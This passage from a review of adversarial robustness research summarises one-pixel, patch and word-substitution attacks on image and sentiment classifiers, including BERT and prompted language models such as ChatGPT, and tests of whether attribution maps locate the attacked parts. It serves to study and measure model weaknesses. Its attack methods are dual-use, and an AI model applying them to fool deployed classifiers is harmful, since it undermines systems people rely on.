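Two design choices also affect the shape of the map. VrdAttack can report at most 200 pixels for a CIFAR-10 image, and its crowding penalty pushes candidates out of dense clusters. A compact weak spot may therefore look sparser than it is. The penalty also partly explains the average distance between the pixels, about six, which Zhao and colleagues present as evidence of diversity.

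The share of vulnerable images is more stable across searches, but it varies between networks of the same design. VGG16 was vulnerable on 31.4% of images in Su and colleagues' tests and on about 60% here. Since Zhao and colleagues also got 58.4% with the older attack, the difference probably comes mostly from the trained networks.

When VrdAttack had to produce a particular wrong label, it succeeded in 5.0% of attempts on ResNet18 and 13.2% on VGG16. Only 1.9% to 3.0% of the vulnerable positions worked for more than one wrong label, so a pixel's vulnerability is usually specific to one mistake, such as labeling a cat as a dog.

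On ImageNet photographs of 224 × 224 pixels, VrdAttack used 800 candidates and a sharing radius of six. It found vulnerable pixels in 11.7% of images for AlexNet and 10.7% for ResNet50. Vulnerable images averaged 28.5 such pixels for AlexNet and 21.6 for ResNet50, or about one pixel in 2,000.

### Objects, backgrounds and different networks

Zhao and colleagues separated the objects in CIFAR-10 images from their backgrounds, using a segmentation program with human help. Between 60.6% and 67.1% of the vulnerable images, depending on the network, had at least one vulnerable pixel in the background. The background held 29.2% to 39.6% of all vulnerable pixels. Changing a vulnerable background pixel lowered confidence in the correct label by 47 to 58 percentage points on average, compared with 55 to 74 for a vulnerable pixel on the object.

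These figures show that a search confined to the object would miss vulnerable pixels in the background. Whether the background is more vulnerable per pixel than the object depends on how much of the image it fills, which Zhao and colleagues do not report. If it fills half of a typical image but holds a third of the vulnerable pixels, it is less vulnerable per pixel.

The pattern across classes suggests that context matters. Vulnerable background pixels were common in images of planes, birds and ships. In a sample of training images, sky appeared in 81% of the plane pictures and sea in 90% of the ship pictures. Changing a background pixel turned ships into planes more often than planes into ships. When the attack turned cats into dogs or dogs into cats, the changed pixel was usually on the animal.

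The vulnerable pixels also differed between networks. Pairs of networks shared 5.4% to 7.9% of them, and all three networks shared 1.2%. These overlaps are low but probably higher than chance. If each network had 40 vulnerable pixels at random positions in the same image, a pair would share about 2% of the combined set and all three about 0.05%. An incomplete search also reduces the measured overlap, since it may find a shared pixel in only one of the networks. Running VrdAttack repeatedly on the same network would show how much of the disagreement comes from the search, but Zhao and colleagues do not report doing this.

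They also tested adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples to make it more resistant to them. They trained ResNet18 with two versions, PGD and TRADES, both using examples that change every pixel slightly.

| Training | Vulnerable images | Pixels per vulnerable image | Share in background | Fall in confidence: object | Fall in confidence: background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
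| Standard | 28.4% | 37.3 | 29.2% | 74.1 points | 58.3 points |
| PGD | 14.0% | 29.0 | 49.2% | 31.4 points | 20.9 points |
| TRADES | 9.7% | 17.8 | 53.6% | 5.0 points | 7.6 points |

Adversarial training reduced the number of vulnerable images, even though neither PGD nor TRADES used one-pixel attacks in training. The background's share of the vulnerable pixels rose mainly because there were fewer on objects. Multiplying the columns gives roughly 26 vulnerable pixels on objects and 11 on the background per vulnerable image with standard training, 15 and 14 with PGD, and 8 and 10 with TRADES. Since far fewer images were vulnerable after adversarial training, the total number of vulnerable background pixels also fell. With TRADES, a fall of only a few points was enough to change the label, so the top two labels were probably already close before the attack in the images that remained vulnerable.

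### Images that no single pixel can flip

VrdAttack returns an empty map for about 72% of the CIFAR-10 images on ResNet18, and for nearly 90% of the ImageNet photographs. An image with an empty map may still be vulnerable to changes in two pixels, or to a slight change in all of them.

Two pixels can also change a label together when neither can do so alone, so even a complete map of single vulnerable pixels would miss some attacks. *Symbolic Execution for Deep Neural Networks* (2018) searched for such pairs in 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. A "2" had only one pixel that could change the label alone, while a "7" had 47. When the attacker could change two pixels, many successful pairs included one of these pixels, but several did not. If the list of single vulnerable pixels was complete, each of those other pairs is a contrastive explanation with two features.

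Zhao and colleagues extended their search to small square patches, in which every pixel can take a different colour. With 2 × 2 patches, the share of vulnerable CIFAR-10 images rose to 51.2% for ResNet18 and 83.2% for VGG16. On ImageNet, 4 × 4 patches succeeded on 28% of images for ResNet50 and 40% for AlexNet. The maps became less precise because a successful patch may include pixels that contribute nothing. On ResNet50, the patches found in an average vulnerable image covered 1,920 pixels, compared with 21.6 in the search for single pixels.

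### Choosing where to put a patch

VrdAttack finds good patch locations by trying them. Other patch attacks choose a location in advance and then optimise the pixels inside it. Dutta and Zhang (2025), in *IAP*, want a patch that changes the label without a person noticing it. For a patch whose corner is at position (i, j), they compute

G(i, j) = Σ J / Sens,

where the sum runs over the pixels that the patch would cover, and they choose the position with the highest total. J comes from Grad-CAM, an attribution method that takes the feature maps of a network's last convolutional layer and weights them by their average gradient for the correct label. It then adds them up and keeps the positive part. Sens estimates how easily a person would notice a change, and it is high where neighbouring pixels have similar colours. Dividing by it favours textured areas, where a change is harder to see.

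This rule treats influence on the original prediction as a stand-in for vulnerability. Zhao and colleagues offer some evidence against this, because in their examples VrdAttack's heatmaps highlight different areas from those of Grad-CAM and another attribution method, Full-Grad. However, they show only example pictures and do not measure how closely the heatmaps agree. They also searched for single pixels, and a region with no vulnerable pixel may still be a good place for a large patch.

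IAP's high success rates do not show whether it chooses good locations for its patches. With a patch covering 14% of the image, it made networks label between 99.1% and 99.6% of ImageNet photographs as "toaster". Two older attacks, which do not hide the patch, reached 93.6% to 100% at the same size. When nearly every attack succeeds, the location cannot make much difference to the success rate, although it may still help to hide the patch. Smaller patches would be a better test, since IAP's success rate on one network fell to 72.2% when the patch covered 2% of the image. Dutta and Zhang describe ablation experiments that vary the patch size, the penalty for visible changes, the update rule and the number of updates, but none that isolate the effect of location.

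Two of the four networks in these tests were Swin Transformers, a type of vision transformer, which processes an image as a collection of small tiles. The pixel searches above used convolutional networks. The success rates on the two transformers were 99.6% and 99.4%, so large patches work on them as well. But the tests did not compare locations, so the results do not show which parts of an image are most vulnerable for a transformer.

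A large patch may not need a location chosen for the specific network it attacks. In another test, Dutta and Zhang used the Grad-CAM map of a ResNet-50 to place patches, then attacked five other networks. The patches changed these networks' labels for 89% to 97% of images. This test was easier than the "toaster" task because any wrong label counted as a success.

### Dividing an attack's effect among regions

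Even when an attack changes every pixel, we can learn which regions matter to it by measuring how much harder it becomes when parts of the image are off limits. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Interpreting Attributions and Interactions of Adversarial Attacks*, divide an image into an 8 × 8 grid and measure how large a perturbation an attack needs when it may change only a given set of regions. A region's Shapley value is how much the required perturbation shrinks when that region becomes available to the attacker, averaged over all orders in which the regions could become available.

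The linear example shows how this differs from an ordinary Shapley attribution. Its weights are 1, −0.4 and 3, and the attacker must lower the score from 0.35 to zero. If cost is the ℓ2 norm of the change, the minimum cost is 0.35 when the attacker can change only feature 1, 0.875 for only feature 2, 0.117 for only feature 3 and 0.110 for all three. The attack cannot succeed if no feature may change, so we set cost(∅) to 1 to give the calculation a finite value.

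| Feature | Shapley value for the prediction | Shapley value for the attack's cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.31 |
| 2 | −0.2 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.53 |

The formula is the same in both columns, but only the second ranks feature 3 first. Shapley values can therefore measure either influence or vulnerability, depending on the quantity they divide. For images, Wang and colleagues make cost(∅) finite by adding a border that the attacker may change when no region of the original image can be changed.

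Wang and colleagues used this method to compare an ℓ2 attack with an ℓ∞ attack on three networks and four image collections. In one portrait, the ℓ∞ perturbation covered the picture evenly, but the regions with high Shapley values were mostly on the face. They also scored the overlap between the two attacks' maps from 0 to 1. Average scores ranged from 0.68 to 0.76 for the Shapley maps and from 0.47 to 0.67 for maps of the perturbations' size. Two maps of independent random values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 would score about 0.5. This suggests that the Shapley values reflect weak areas of the image that are relevant to both attacks, but each average comes from only ten images.

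The grid limits precision, since each region covers one sixty-fourth of the image. Finding the Shapley values also takes a lot of computation. There are 2⁶⁴ sets of regions, so Wang and colleagues sample them, but each sampled set requires a separate attack. If an attack fails to find the smallest perturbation, the error carries over into the values.

They also use Shapley values to study how the pixels of one finished perturbation interact. Each pixel's value is its share of the rise in the wrong label's score relative to the correct label's. For a group of changed pixels, they compare the Shapley value of the group, treated as a single unit, with the sum of its pixels' separate values. A large difference means the pixels interact strongly, and a clustering procedure joins such pixels into components. These components often did not match recognisable parts of the image. One component in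 a portrait included the neck, some hair and other areas with no obvious meaning. Structured attacks, which group their changes into blocks, also look for patterns of this kind. Other researchers have compared these attacks with class activation maps such as Grad-CAM.

Adversarial training moved these components towards the object. The share located mainly in the foreground rose from 63–69% to 79–85% on photographs of birds, and from 56–66% to 86–90% on the Pascal VOC collection. Zhao and colleagues, by contrast, found a larger share of vulnerable pixels in the background after adversarial training, but they measured something different. Wang and colleagues studied attacks that could spread small changes over the whole image, and they cropped their photographs to the object. Zhao and colleagues let a single pixel take any colour and counted only the pixels that could change the label by themselves.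 The same kind of training may well move one type of weakness towards the object and leave the other more evenly divided between object and background, so a map made for one type of attack may be a poor guide to the other.

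## Experiments that search for vulnerable words in sentiment classifiers

An attacker substituting words in a long review cannot try every combination of substitutes and must choose which words to try replacing first. Most attacks choose by attribution score, so their results show how well a word's influence on the classifier predicts its vulnerability.

### Ranking the words and trying substitutes

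TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, works in two steps. It first ranks the words by a form of occlusion. With F_Y(X) as the classifier's probability for the original label Y on text X, the score of word wᵢ is

Iᵢ = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X without wᵢ).

If deleting the word changes the label, TextFooler also adds the rise in the new label's probability to the word's score. With only two labels, this never changes the order of the words, because a deletion that changes the label lowers F_Y below one half and so already causes a larger fall than any deletion that doesn't.

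In the second step, TextFooler works down the list, skipping common words such as "the". For each word it collects up to 50 close neighbours from an embedding space designed to place synonyms together. It keeps those with the same part of speech and drops any that change the meaning of the text too much, as measured by a separate sentence encoder. If any remaining substitutes flip the label, the attack inserts the one that best preserves the meaning and stops. Otherwise it inserts the substitute that most reduces the classifier's confidence and moves on to the next word.

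Jin and colleagues tested this attack on BERT, a language model pre-trained on large amounts of text and then trained further to classify reviews. On MR, a set of film-review sentences averaging 20 words, the attack cut accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5% and changed 16.7% of the words. On the longer IMDB reviews, accuracy fell from 90.9% to 13.6% with 6.1% of the words changed. The attack ran the classifier 166 times per text on MR and 1,134 times on IMDB. Attackers try to keep the number of these runs, called queries, low because online services limit or charge for them.

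### Three ranking rules on a five-word review

A small linear classifier shows how the ranking can mislead. It scores the review "The film was quietly moving" by adding the weights of the words to a bias of −0.9. The weights are 0.1 for "film", 0.2 for "quietly", 1.1 for "moving", and zero for "The" and "was". The score is 0.1 + 0.2 + 1.1 − 0.9 = 0.5, so the label is positive. The attacker has one allowed substitute each for "film", "quietly" and "moving".

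| Word | Weight | Fall in score if deleted | Allowed substitute | Fall in score if substituted | Score after that substitution alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| film | 0.1 | 0.1 | movie (0.0) | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| quietly | 0.2 | 0.2 | softly (−0.5) | 0.7 | −0.2 |
| moving | 1.1 | 1.1 | touching (0.9) | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Deletion ranks "moving" first, but the only substitute for that word is nearly as positive. Replacing "quietly" with "softly" is the only single change that flips the label. TextFooler's procedure would first change "moving" to "touching", which lowers the score to 0.3, and then change "quietly" to "softly", which lowers it to −0.4. The attack succeeds but changes two words when one was enough. Someone who treated every changed word as part of the weak spot would wrongly include "moving". Restoring the changed words one at a time would reveal the mistake, because "The film was softly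 moving" still scores below zero.

PWWS (probability weighted word saliency), a rule that Ren and colleagues proposed in 2019, also takes the substitutes into account. As Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) describe it in *Searching for a Search Method*, the score of a word is

Hᵢ = (fall when an "unknown word" marker replaces wᵢ) × (largest fall from any allowed substitute for wᵢ).

If the marker has zero weight, the scores in the example are 0.01 for "film", 0.14 for "quietly" and 0.22 for "moving". "Moving" still ranks first because its high influence outweighs its weak substitute. The order changes if a softmax first turns the three deletion scores into positive shares that add up to one. The products then become 0.02 for "film", 0.16 for "quietly" and 0.11 for "moving", so "quietly" ranks first.

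Gradient ranking scores each word by ‖∂L/∂eᵢ‖, the length of the gradient of the classifier's loss L with respect to the word's embedding eᵢ. Computing this gradient requires access to the model's internals. Suppose the linear classifier computes each word's weight as u·eᵢ, with the same vector u at every position. The gradient is then the same multiple of u for every word, so all the words get the same score, even though only "quietly" has a substitute that flips the label.

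### Searching without a ranking

Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, searched for vulnerable words without ranking them by importance. Their attack starts with 60 altered copies of a review. To make each copy, it picks a word at random, favouring words with many close neighbours in the embedding space. A language model filters out neighbours that do not fit the context, and the attack inserts the remaining one that most raises the probability of the wrong label. In each later generation, it combines pairs of copies by taking each word from one or the other at random, then alters one more word. Copies with a higher probability of the wrong label are more likely to be chosen for pairing. The search ends when a copy flips the label, or after 20 generations.

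In the example, each of the three words has one substitute and would be equally likely to be selected. The 60 starting copies would almost certainly include one with "softly", so the attack would succeed at once with a single change.

Alzantot and colleagues attacked an LSTM, a network that reads a text word by word, on IMDB reviews shortened to 100 words, changing at most 20% of the words in each. Their population search succeeded on 97% of the reviews and changed 14.7% of the words on average. A greedy search that applied the same alteration step to a single copy succeeded on 52% and changed 19%. Neither version ranked the words by influence, so the difference shows the benefit of keeping and recombining many candidates.

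One review called the acting, plot and choice of actors "terrible". The attack replaced "terrible" with "horrific" or "horrifying", "considered" with "regarded", and "kids" with "youngsters". The classifier's prediction changed from negative with 78% confidence to positive with 60% confidence, although a reader would not find the new version more positive. To check whether such changes preserve the correct label, Alzantot and colleagues asked 20 volunteers to label 100 altered reviews, and their answers matched the original sentiment 92.3% of the time. Most of the altered reviews were therefore probably genuine adversarial examples, although a review can keep its sentiment while its meaning changes.

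### Ranked order against random order

The most direct way to test a ranking is to replace it with a random order and leave the rest of the attack unchanged. Jin and colleagues did this for TextFooler on BERT. Accuracy on MR after the attack was 68.3% with words chosen at random, compared with 11.5% for the ranked attack. But the researchers held the share of changed words at 16.7%, or about three words in a typical sentence, so the random attack had to find the right words within that limit.

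Yoo and colleagues let the attack continue through the whole text instead. They compared several orders using the same substitutes and limits for each, whereas these had often differed in earlier comparisons. The table gives their results for BERT on MR and on Yelp, a set of longer reviews of businesses. "Close neighbours" are words with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 in the embedding space. HowNet is a dictionary of word meanings that offers many more substitutes. Each cell gives the success rate, followed by the average number of queries per successful attack.

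| Order | MR, close neighbours | MR, HowNet | Yelp, close neighbours | Yelp, HowNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 17.6%; 12 | 48.8%; 49 | 29.9%; 61 | 72.3%; 279 |
| Deletion | 17.0%; 29 | 53.6%; 59 | 33.7%; 189 | 91.9%; 364 |
| Gradient | 19.8%; 14 | 56.6%; 46 | 33.2%; 55 | 77.6%; 189 |
| PWWS | 21.0%; 41 | 73.6%; 205 | 35.3%; 259 | 95.1%; 1,300 |
| Greedy search | 20.6%; 35 | 78.6%; 214 | 39.5%; 810 | 93.2%; 3,668 |

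Greedy search uses no ranking. It tries every allowed substitute at every position, keeps the most damaging change and repeats.

Deletion ranking gave no measurable benefit on MR with close neighbours, where a difference of a point or two among 500 sentences could be chance. On Yelp with HowNet, it raised the success rate by almost 20 points. The order can affect success even without a query limit because each word may change only once and the altered text must stay similar to the original. Early changes that do little to mislead the classifier therefore leave less room for later ones.

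Knowing about the substitutes often helped more than knowing the word's influence. On MR with HowNet, deletion closed about one sixth of the gap between random order and greedy search, while PWWS closed about five sixths. This fits the film example, where the decisive fact is that "softly" has a negative weight. PWWS needs extra queries to get this information. In 8 of the 15 experiments that Yoo and colleagues ran, it used more queries than greedy search.

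Whether an attribution finds weak words faster also depends on whether speed is measured in queries or in changed words. Deletion needs one query per word before the attack can start, so random order did better at the smallest query budgets and deletion overtook it as the budget grew. The number of changed words matters more for locating a weak spot, since every unnecessary change makes the location less precise. Yoo and colleagues measured this on reviews that all their search methods had attacked successfully. On Yelp with HowNet, random order changed 7.5% of the words, deletion 5.1%, PWWS 3.1% and greedy search 2.5%.

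In *Don't Search for a Search Method*, Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021) went further and chose the substitutes at random too. Their results for BERT on MR, with and without limits on the altered text's similarity to the original, are as follows.

| Attack | Success with limits | Queries | Success without limits | Queries | Words changed without limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random word, random substitute, one pass | 11.5% | 5 | 68.3% | 12 | 50.6% |
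| Same, with repeated passes | 17.3% | 15 | 98.7% | 16 | 37.5% |
| Random order, best substitute | 16.8% | 13 | 99.6% | 173 | 20.2% |
| Deletion order, best substitute | 17.0% | 30 | 99.8% | 148 | 16.4% |
| Greedy search | 20.6% | 35 | 100% | 1,112 | 9.2% |

With the limits in place, a word has 0.72 acceptable neighbours on average, even before the checks on grammar and sentence meaning. An attack therefore cannot replace most words, so ranking them makes little difference. Without the limits, nearly any method succeeds. Berger and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks are poor tests of search methods, because the constraints are too strict and the classifiers too easy to break.

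The last column shows that the benchmarks can still reveal differences in localisation. Without limits, the repeated random attack flipped almost every label with about 16 queries, but it changed more than a third of the words. Greedy search needed 70 times as many queries and changed fewer than a tenth of the words. A method can therefore find an adversarial example in very few queries and still be of little use for locating the vulnerable words.

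For short texts, ranking may not be necessary. The first round of greedy search tests every single-word substitution, so it finds every word whose replacement alone can flip the label.

### Whether better attributions help

Deletion is one of the simplest attribution methods, so a more refined one might find weak words sooner. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *LimeAttack*, tried LIME in a setting where the attacker sees only the predicted label. Deletion is of little use there because removing one word rarely changes the label. LimeAttack instead masks random groups of words, records the label each time, and fits a linear model

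g = θ₀ + Σ θᵢzᵢ,

where zᵢ is 1 if word i is present and 0 if it is masked. Copies closer to the original text count for more in the fit, and θᵢ becomes the importance of word i. LimeAttack then tries substitutes in that order, keeping up to ten altered versions of the text at a time.

Using LIME instead of a random order raised the success rate against BERT from 30.1% to 39.3% on MR and from 32.1% to 36.5% on SST-2, a version of the SST film-review sentences. The average number of queries fell only slightly, from 157 to 153 on MR and from 148 to 133 on SST-2.

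The design of the attack may explain part of this gain. With ten versions of the text and up to 50 substitutes per word, one position can use 500 queries, so the limit of 1,000 queries may run out after about three words. The order in which the attack tries words then determines which ones it reaches. An attack also counted as successful only if it changed less than 10% of the words, which means a single word in a sentence of up to 20 words. MR sentences average 18 words in these experiments, so testing every substitute for each word of an average sentence takes at most 900 queries. This exhaustive test would fit within the limit and find every one-word attack without a ranking.

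LIME can also have the same weakness as deletion. In the film example, the label is positive whenever "moving" is present and negative whenever it is masked, regardless of the other words. With enough masked copies, LIME assigns all the importance to "moving" and none to "quietly".

When the attacker can see the classifier's probabilities, LIME has no advantage over deletion. Zhu and colleagues found that the two rankings succeeded about equally often against BERT on MR, but the attack changed 17.4% of the words with LIME and 16.3% with deletion. They also tried replacing LIME with SHAP, which is based on Shapley values, or with a decision tree. With a limit of 100 queries, the three success rates were within half a percentage point of one another, and with 2,000 queries, SHAP and the decision tree were about two points ahead of LIME. These gains are small compared with the difference that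 PWWS made by considering the substitutes.

An attacker can also learn a ranking from another model. Hossam, Le and colleagues (2020), in *Explain2Attack*, trained a network on a different set of reviews to select the few words that are most informative about the label. They then used its scores to rank the words of the reviews they attacked. This removes the need for deletion queries to the target. They compared it with TextFooler:

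| Classifier and data | Accuracy after attack: TextFooler | Accuracy after attack: Explain2Attack | Queries: TextFooler | Queries: Explain2Attack | Words changed: TextFooler | Words changed: Explain2Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, IMDB | 11.9% | 11.3% | 981 | 874 | 18.7 | 22.0 |
| BERT, MR | 13.6% | 13.3% | 182 | 184 | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| LSTM, IMDB | 0.04% | 0.06% | 500 | 441 | 7.6 | 11.3 |

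The learned ranking needed fewer queries on long reviews but was less precise. Explain2Attack changed more words on average in all eight combinations of classifier and data. An IMDB review has about 215 words, so dropping the deletion step should save about 215 queries. The total for BERT fell by only 107, which suggests that the attack used about half of the saved queries on extra substitutions. A random order also needs no ranking queries, but Hossam and colleagues did not test one, so their results do not show how much the learned scores contributed. A follow-up, *Improved and Efficient Text Adversarial Attacks using Target Information* (2021), trained the ranking network on the target classifier's outputs, which raised success and lowered query counts on most of its datasets.

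That improvement may be partly because weak spots differ between classifiers, as they did for pixels. When Jin and colleagues gave the other two classifiers IMDB reviews that TextFooler had altered to fool BERT, the LSTM still labelled 85.1% correctly and the convolutional network 84.1%. A ranking learned from one model may therefore pick out words whose substitutes have little effect on another.

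Attention weights are another possible guide to vulnerable words. In *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2021) trained a text generator to rewrite Yelp reviews so that they fool a classifier. In one version, the generator could rewrite only the words with the highest attention weights in an LSTM classifier and had to copy the rest. Copying barely changed the classifier's accuracy on the altered reviews (77.4% with copying, 76.6% without), but it raised BLEU, a measure of overlap with the original text, from 79.9 to 85.7. Copying most of a review would raise the overlap no matter which words the generator could change, so a fair test of the attention weights would also need a version that rewrites randomly chosen words.

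*A Grey-box Text Attack Framework using Explainable AI* (2025) proposed an attack that uses explanation methods to choose which words to replace with synonyms. It takes the same basic approach as the earlier attacks and has the same problem, because the influential words that the explanation identifies may have no damaging substitute.

### Whether some kinds of word are weaker

If vulnerable words tended to be of a certain type, an attacker could find them without querying the classifier. Samadi and Sullivan (2024), in *Evaluating Text Classification Robustness to Part-of-Speech Adversarial Examples*, looked for such a pattern in a convolutional sentiment classifier. They made 100 copies of each of 990 IMDB reviews and deleted ten random words from every copy. This fooled the classifier on 12,873 of the 99,000 copies (13%). The deleted words included at least one noun in 81.7% of these successes,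 at least one verb in 77.5% and at least one adjective in 68.4%.

These percentages mean little without the corresponding figures for failed attacks, because common types of word will appear in most successful attacks simply because they are common. If one word in six were a noun, for example, about 84% of random sets of ten words would include one, whether or not the attack succeeded.

Samadi and Sullivan then trained a second network to predict which deletions of nouns, verbs and adjectives would fool the classifier, and kept the 100 altered reviews it rated most promising. The classifier's accuracy on these reviews was as follows.

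| Data | Before deletion | 1% deleted | 5% deleted | 10% deleted | 15% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 97% | 54% | 73% | 62% | 61% |
| Amazon | 91% | 85% | 70% | 58% | 43% |
| Yelp | 92% | 81% | 55% | 18% | 15% |

Accuracy fell steadily as more words were deleted from Amazon and Yelp reviews, but on IMDB the smallest deletion reduced it most. Samadi and Sullivan take this to mean that a few critical words matter more than the number deleted. Chance may also have contributed, since each test used only 100 selected reviews. Deletion is a poor test of vulnerability because removing a word such as "moving" can remove the review's opinion, which may change the correct label along with the prediction. The experiment is therefore better evidence of which words the classifier relies on than of where a synonym could cause an error.

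### Language models as sentiment classifiers

A large language model can classify sentiment without special training if the prompt asks for a one-word answer, "positive" or "negative". Zhu and colleagues attacked several models prompted this way, using 100 MR sentences and at most 100 queries per sentence.

| Model | Accuracy before attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (text-davinci-003) | 82% | 61% |
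| DeBERTa-L | 79% | 52% |
| BART-L | 87% | 42% |
| Flan-T5-L | 93% | 28% |
| ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo) | 92% | 25% |

The attacks changed 5% to 6% of the words, or about one word per sentence, so a single synonym could sometimes change the label even for models far larger than BERT. All five models are old, so the rates are not reliable estimates for current ones.

Zhu and colleagues observe that the more accurate models were generally harder to attack. This may be partly because their formula for attack success counts every text that the model misclassifies after the attack, which may include texts it had already misclassified. Such texts could account for up to 8 of the 25 percentage points in ChatGPT's attack success rate, and up to 18 of the 61 in GPT-3's.

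Some altered reviews that fool BERT also fooled ChatGPT. These included four of the 20 examples from LimeAttack and two to four of the 20 from each of four other attacks. These numbers are too small to rank the attacks.

The comparison of LIME with random order covered only BERT, so it is unclear whether LIME's ranking helped against the language models. An experiment could test this by trying every substitute in a short sentence and checking how high LIME ranks the words whose replacement flips the label.

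## Tests of explanation maps against known perturbations

Attribution maps are hard to score because there is usually no correct answer to compare them with. Researchers can create one by altering a chosen part of an input until the model's label changes. They then check whether a map of the altered input highlights that part. This tests whether the map finds tampering, but a map that does well may still be a poor guide to vulnerability.

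In the linear classifier with three features, gradient-times-input gave feature 3 an attribution of zero on the original input (0.55, 0.5, 0), although that feature was the weak spot. If an attacker lowers feature 3 to −0.3, the classifier's score falls to −0.55 and the attributions become 0.55, −0.2 and −0.9. Feature 3 is now the main reason for the negative label, so gradient-times-input identifies the weak spot only after the attack.

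The method can also miss tampering. Suppose feature 3 cannot change, so the attacker moves features 1 and 2 to 0.25 and 0.8. The score falls by 0.42 to −0.07, and feature 1 causes 0.3 of that fall. But feature 1 still has a positive attribution of 0.25, so it appears to count against the negative label. Gradient-times-input compares the altered input with zero, but tampering is a change from the original input, which the person reading the map rarely has.

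### Attacks confined to one region

*Recovering Localized Adversarial Attacks* used 112 photographs that the researchers took themselves, so none could have been in the training data of the classifier, Inception v3. A program divided each photograph into regions by colour. The researchers attacked up to ten of the largest regions in each photograph, one at a time, changing only the pixels inside that region until the classifier labelled the photograph "wolf spider". This produced 608 adversarial examples.

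The researchers compared three explanation methods: the plain gradient, guided backpropagation and LIME. Guided backpropagation also computes a gradient but discards negative signals on the way back through the network. On images, LIME scores patches of similar pixels, called superpixels. For each adversarial example, they took LIME's top superpixel, then its top two, and so on up to 20, and allowed the gradient methods the same number of pixels each time. This gave 12,160 explanations per method.

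They scored the overlap between the highlighted pixels P and the attacked region C in two ways:

- The Jaccard index is |P ∩ C| / |P ∪ C|, the number of pixels in both sets divided by the number in either.
- The Hamming-based likeness is 1 − h/N, where h is the number of pixels that belong to only one of the two sets and N is the number of pixels in the image.

Suppose an image has 100 pixels, the attack covers 10 of them, and a map highlights 20, including 5 of the attacked ones. The Jaccard index is 5/25 = 0.2, but the likeness is 0.8 because it also counts the 75 pixels outside both sets as matches. A map that highlights nothing would have a higher likeness, 0.9, but a Jaccard index of zero.

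LIME did best on both measures. Its average rank on the Jaccard index was 1.36, where 1 is best and 3 is worst, compared with 2.06 for guided backpropagation and 2.58 for the plain gradient. Each method's rank on the likeness measure was almost the same as its rank on the Jaccard index. The researchers conclude that all three methods find a substantial part of the attacked region and do clearly better than chance. However, average ranks do not show how large the overlap was, and the researchers present a comparison with randomly chosen pixels for only one photograph.

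The design also favours LIME, because each attack filled one connected region and LIME highlights connected patches, whereas a gradient map may scatter its highest values across the image. But LIME divided the images with a different program from the one that defined the attacked regions, so it could almost never match a region exactly.

### Whether the highlighted segments carry the attack

In *Constructing adversarial examples to investigate the plausibility of explanations*, Hoedt, Praher and colleagues (2022) let their main attacks alter the whole input. They then divided the perturbation into segments and used an explanation method to select the most important ones. They added only those segments of the perturbation to the original input and recorded how often the label changed, which they call the label-flip rate.

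Hoedt and colleagues' first classifier detects singing in short excerpts of music. Its input is a spectrogram, an image that shows how strong each frequency is over time, and LIME scored rectangular segments of it. LIME's top three segments changed "singing" to "no singing" in 32% of cases and "no singing" to "singing" in 41%. A simple baseline that picks the segments with the largest perturbation did better than LIME for almost every number of segments.

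This baseline can't serve as a detector because it requires knowing the perturbation in advance. It also never runs the classifier, so it can't explain how the classifier works. Yet it was better at picking out the segments that carried the attack. A method can therefore score high at locating a perturbation without being faithful, that is, without reflecting how the classifier reaches its predictions.

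Hoedt and colleagues ran the same test on five ImageNet classifiers, using an attack that can change every pixel slightly. They divided each image into 16 squares or about 11 superpixels. To compare gradient maps with LIME, they averaged the absolute pixel scores within each segment. The table gives label-flip rates for the top three segments.

| Classifier | LIME, superpixels | Plain gradient, superpixels | Guided backpropagation, superpixels | LIME, squares | Plain gradient, squares | Guided backpropagation, squares |
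|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 68.5% | 57.8% | 60.2% | 41.1% | 41.5% | 43.8% |
| VGG16 | 55.4% | 40.6% | 49.4% | 28.1% | 27.7% | 31.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 44.7% | 27.1% | 36.2% | 17.5% | 15.4% | 17.6% |
| DenseNet161 | 37.8% | 22.8% | 19.4% | 13.9% | 12.3% | 9.3% |
| Inception v3 | 40.9% | 26.5% | 27.9% | 15.1% | 14.5% | 13.0% |

LIME was clearly ahead with superpixels but not with squares. Segment size may explain this, because LIME measures the effect of hiding a whole segment and so may give higher scores to large superpixels, which also contain more of the perturbation. Averaging the gradient within a segment removes any such effect of size. Squares are all the same size, so LIME would have no such advantage with them.

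The rates are higher for superpixels partly because three of 11 superpixels cover more of an average image than three of 16 squares. When Hoedt and colleagues added equal percentages of the segments, LIME still did better with superpixels, but the gradient methods did better with squares.

Label-flip rates can be low even when the segments chosen using the maps are good choices. If an attack depends on small changes everywhere, there may be no three segments that are enough to change the label. On images, the explanation methods did at least as well as the baseline, and slightly better on AlexNet and Inception v3. The baseline is probably weaker on images because the attack limits every pixel to the same maximum change, so the size of the perturbation varies less between segments.

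The highlighted segments may also be vulnerable when the label doesn't flip. The test reuses pieces of an attack designed for the whole image, and a new attack confined to the same three segments might succeed. The label-flip rate is therefore a lower bound on how often the highlighted segments form a vulnerable region.

Hoedt and colleagues also tested smaller attacks, keeping only the one, three or five segments with the largest perturbation and using the cases in which these alone changed the label. When they altered one segment of a spectrogram, LIME ranked it first in fewer than half of the 52 cases. On images, with Inception v3, all 13 methods missed a single altered segment in more than half of cases. With three or five altered segments, the methods typically found between one and three. This is weak evidence of success, because choosing five of 11 superpixels at random would find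 2.3 of five altered ones on average.

### The same test on a review

These two studies covered photographs and music but not text. The design would also work for sentiment classifiers. One could attack reviews by replacing words, keep the reviews whose predicted label changed, and check how highly an explanation map of each altered review ranks the replaced words.

In the earlier five-word example, replacing "quietly" with "softly" changed the review's predicted label to negative. "Softly" is the only word with a negative weight (−0.5), so deletion scores computed for the negative label would rank it first. Before the attack, deletion had ranked "moving" first.

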